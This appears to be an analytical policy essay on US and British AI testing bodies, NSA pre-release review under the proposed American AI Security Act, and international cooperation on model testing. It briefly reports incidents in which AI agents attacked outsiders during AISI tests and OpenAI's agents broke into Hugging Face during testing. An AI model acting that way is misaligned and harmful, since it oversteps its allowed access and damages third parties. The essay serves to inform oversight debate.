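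CAISI's tests had little influence on the decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, formally imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Transformer names seven officials who took part in the first White House discussions of Mythos, none of them from CAISI.

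CAISI apparently tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. He did not hold technical meetings with Anthropic until the Monday after those first discussions. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

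Transformer's account relies partly on anonymous sources, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI security work. Still, the order of events is revealing, because officials who want to know how dangerous a model is would normally ask the testers before choosing a response. A testing office shouldn't decide on export controls by itself, though, because they affect trade and foreign policy as well as safety.

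Fall resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the head of NIST was also its acting director. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

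The new name of the Pentagon's AI office probably means little, but its new reporting line matters much more. In September, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office changed its name too, and the department said its programmes would continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June lend the second view some support, because the White House made the key decisions without CAISI. If the arrangement had existed then, the testers might at least have given their views first.

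Both could be true, because an adviser can gain influence by giving up the right to contradict in public the person it advises. People outside government can see the missing reports and the vacant director's post, but they can't easily verify private influence, so the public evidence is stronger for a loss of independence than for a gain in influence. A new published assessment, especially one unwelcome to a large American company, would be good evidence against that view.

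### What makes AISI influential?

Britain's AISI can't force a company to do anything either. Yet Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. CAISI may have reported some privately. Its staff can do such work, as they helped OpenAI find a serious flaw in its agent in 2025.

This is partly because AISI has more than three times as many staff. Companies also get free expert testing, which lets them fix a flaw before a customer or a criminal finds it. A company that refused would lose this help, and people might reasonably suspect it was hiding something.

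AISI also has connections through which a worrying result can reach decision-makers, even without a law requiring it. In the summer of 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre, which turns AISI's findings into advice, is part of GCHQ.

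The British division of work is fairly clear. AISI finds out what models can do, the National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations defend themselves, and the new AIBL is to work on detecting and treating disease. AISI tests both hacking and biology, so Britain doesn't have the gap between the two that America has. The October funding package may make the division less clear, because it includes a unit to investigate rogue AI agents and a centre to find exposed computer systems, which are close to what AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre already do.

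This kind of influence is also fragile, because a developer can end its cooperation and a new prime minister can choose a different adviser. Companies also have to trust AISI with unprotected models, and the July incident, in which agents attacked outsiders during AISI's own tests, probably made that harder. Washington could copy AISI's staffing and its habit of publishing, but the personal links would be harder to reproduce. The removal of Burns suggests that ties to industry can even count against a director there.

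### A tester that publishes, or an agency that keeps secrets?

The NSA has advantages as a tester. It employs some of the government's best hackers, knows what foreign spies are trying to do, and can run a model on classified networks. Its staff have security clearances, so they can compare what a model produces with secret attack methods. CAISI's civilian staff can do some of this only with the NSA's help.

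A civilian agency can make its findings public. CAISI used to share test results with outside researchers and the public, but analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies had more control. Without published results, other scientists can't check the tests for mistakes.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, warns that a classified process lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. A developer might not learn that its model had become subject to review until officials called. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, sees a related danger in having security officials lead the Super Intelligence Force. He told the Associated Press that the focus on national security overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

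The NSA also has divided interests. Part of its job is to break into foreign computers, so a model that is unusually good at hacking could be useful to the agency as well as dangerous to the country. CAISI has a milder conflict because it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth. A department that wants American AI to sell well may not welcome bad news about it.

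Lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to get round these problems. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June provides for a study of whether to take the centre out of NIST, and some members have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department. Energy is probably the strongest candidate, because it already employs scientists with clearances and its nuclear specialists turned secret knowledge into warning signs that Anthropic could use. A draft from the same sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposes a looser arrangement, with Energy, NIST and the National Science Foundation running a shared facility for evaluating AI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes the facility as open to public and private laboratories.

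CAISI could run the unclassified tests and publish the scores, while the NSA could run the secret ones and tell CAISI and the developer what it safely can. This makes the choice between them less stark than the argument in Washington suggests. The June order already allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". AISI, a civilian body with close ties to an intelligence agency, works in much this way.

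### The American AI Security Act

A bill now before the House would instead require AI developers to undergo a review by the NSA. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to certain powerful models before release, and again after substantial changes. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

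The NSA would check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could extend it once by another 30. A developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Gottheimer says the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He mainly argues that a voluntary test can't replace a government review because a developer can refuse it. He also thinks private testing firms lack the capacity and clearances to do the job. The Congressional Research Service sees similar weaknesses in the present scheme: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered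 model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger.

The bill would also put someone in charge of biological risk, which the June order didn't do. But the NSA would have to borrow biologists from CAISI, the Energy Department or the health agencies, and even with the extension, it wouldn't have time for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices.

Staffing would matter more than almost anything in the text. If ten developers each submitted four models or major updates a year, and each review took 30 days, the NSA would have about three reviews under way at any time (40 × 30 / 365), or between six and seven if every extension were used. If it couldn't keep up, developers would release models when the deadline passed, and the compulsory review would protect people no better than a voluntary one. The deadline is still sensible, because without it an agency could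 block a product by doing nothing.

Defenders of the voluntary approach worry about delay. Sacks and other White House advisers have warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever runs it, could slow deployment and hold back innovation. A voluntary scheme can also change quickly as models change, while a definition written into law may be out of date within a year. Companies that cooperate willingly also tend to share more than the legal minimum, and AISI's experience supports this.

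The present system is unpredictable, which weakens that defence. Anthropic lost 19 days of business to an export control that a few officials argued over in private. A company might reasonably prefer a law with a 60-day limit and a written list of dangers, even if it disliked the review itself. Gottheimer's bill should therefore be compared with how the White House now responds when a model alarms officials.

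Neither approach would have prevented the worst incident of the year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. A review before release would have come too late. Such a review would also be hard to apply to a Chinese developer that publishes its weights from Beijing. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices but would not stop anyone else from using them.

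Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in January if it doesn't pass before then. The new Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety that plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which covers incident reports, and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

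Trump's order expressly rules out using its framework to create compulsory licensing, so he might veto a law that came close to it. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In Congress, some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

### Joint work between countries

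The United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024 to cooperate on testing. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both tests covered hacking and biology, and the institutes published the results. The memorandum still exists, though according to Transformer, Britain's AISI has been better than the US CAISI at the work the memorandum describes.

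Cooperation is attractive because good tests are expensive to build and every country needs similar ones. Britain can offer its cyber ranges, and the United States has the AI companies, the nuclear specialists and a far larger intelligence service. The two countries have also shared secrets for decades, so they can discuss dangerous results more easily than a larger group could.

That larger group began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In their first joint exercise, members tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, on whether it made up facts about a given text, and on its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.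 Until the institutes agree on such details, their scores may not be comparable, even for the same model and questions.

In July 2025, the network's members moved on to AI agents, testing whether they would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. These exercises have been more useful for improving testing methods than for deciding whether a particular model is safe. The network can't compel developers to take part, and some members wouldn't want to share their most dangerous findings with the others.

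American participation depends on who represents the United States. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have the Energy Department and NIST jointly lead American work with like-minded governments on international AI standards, and would expressly exclude China from that work. This would put two more agencies in charge of one task, but it would at least write the task into law.

CAISI and AISI worked together again in July 2026, when they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Their joint findings became public about a month after the White House told CAISI to stop issuing its own reports, so the halt was not complete, at least for a Chinese model assessed with a British partner.
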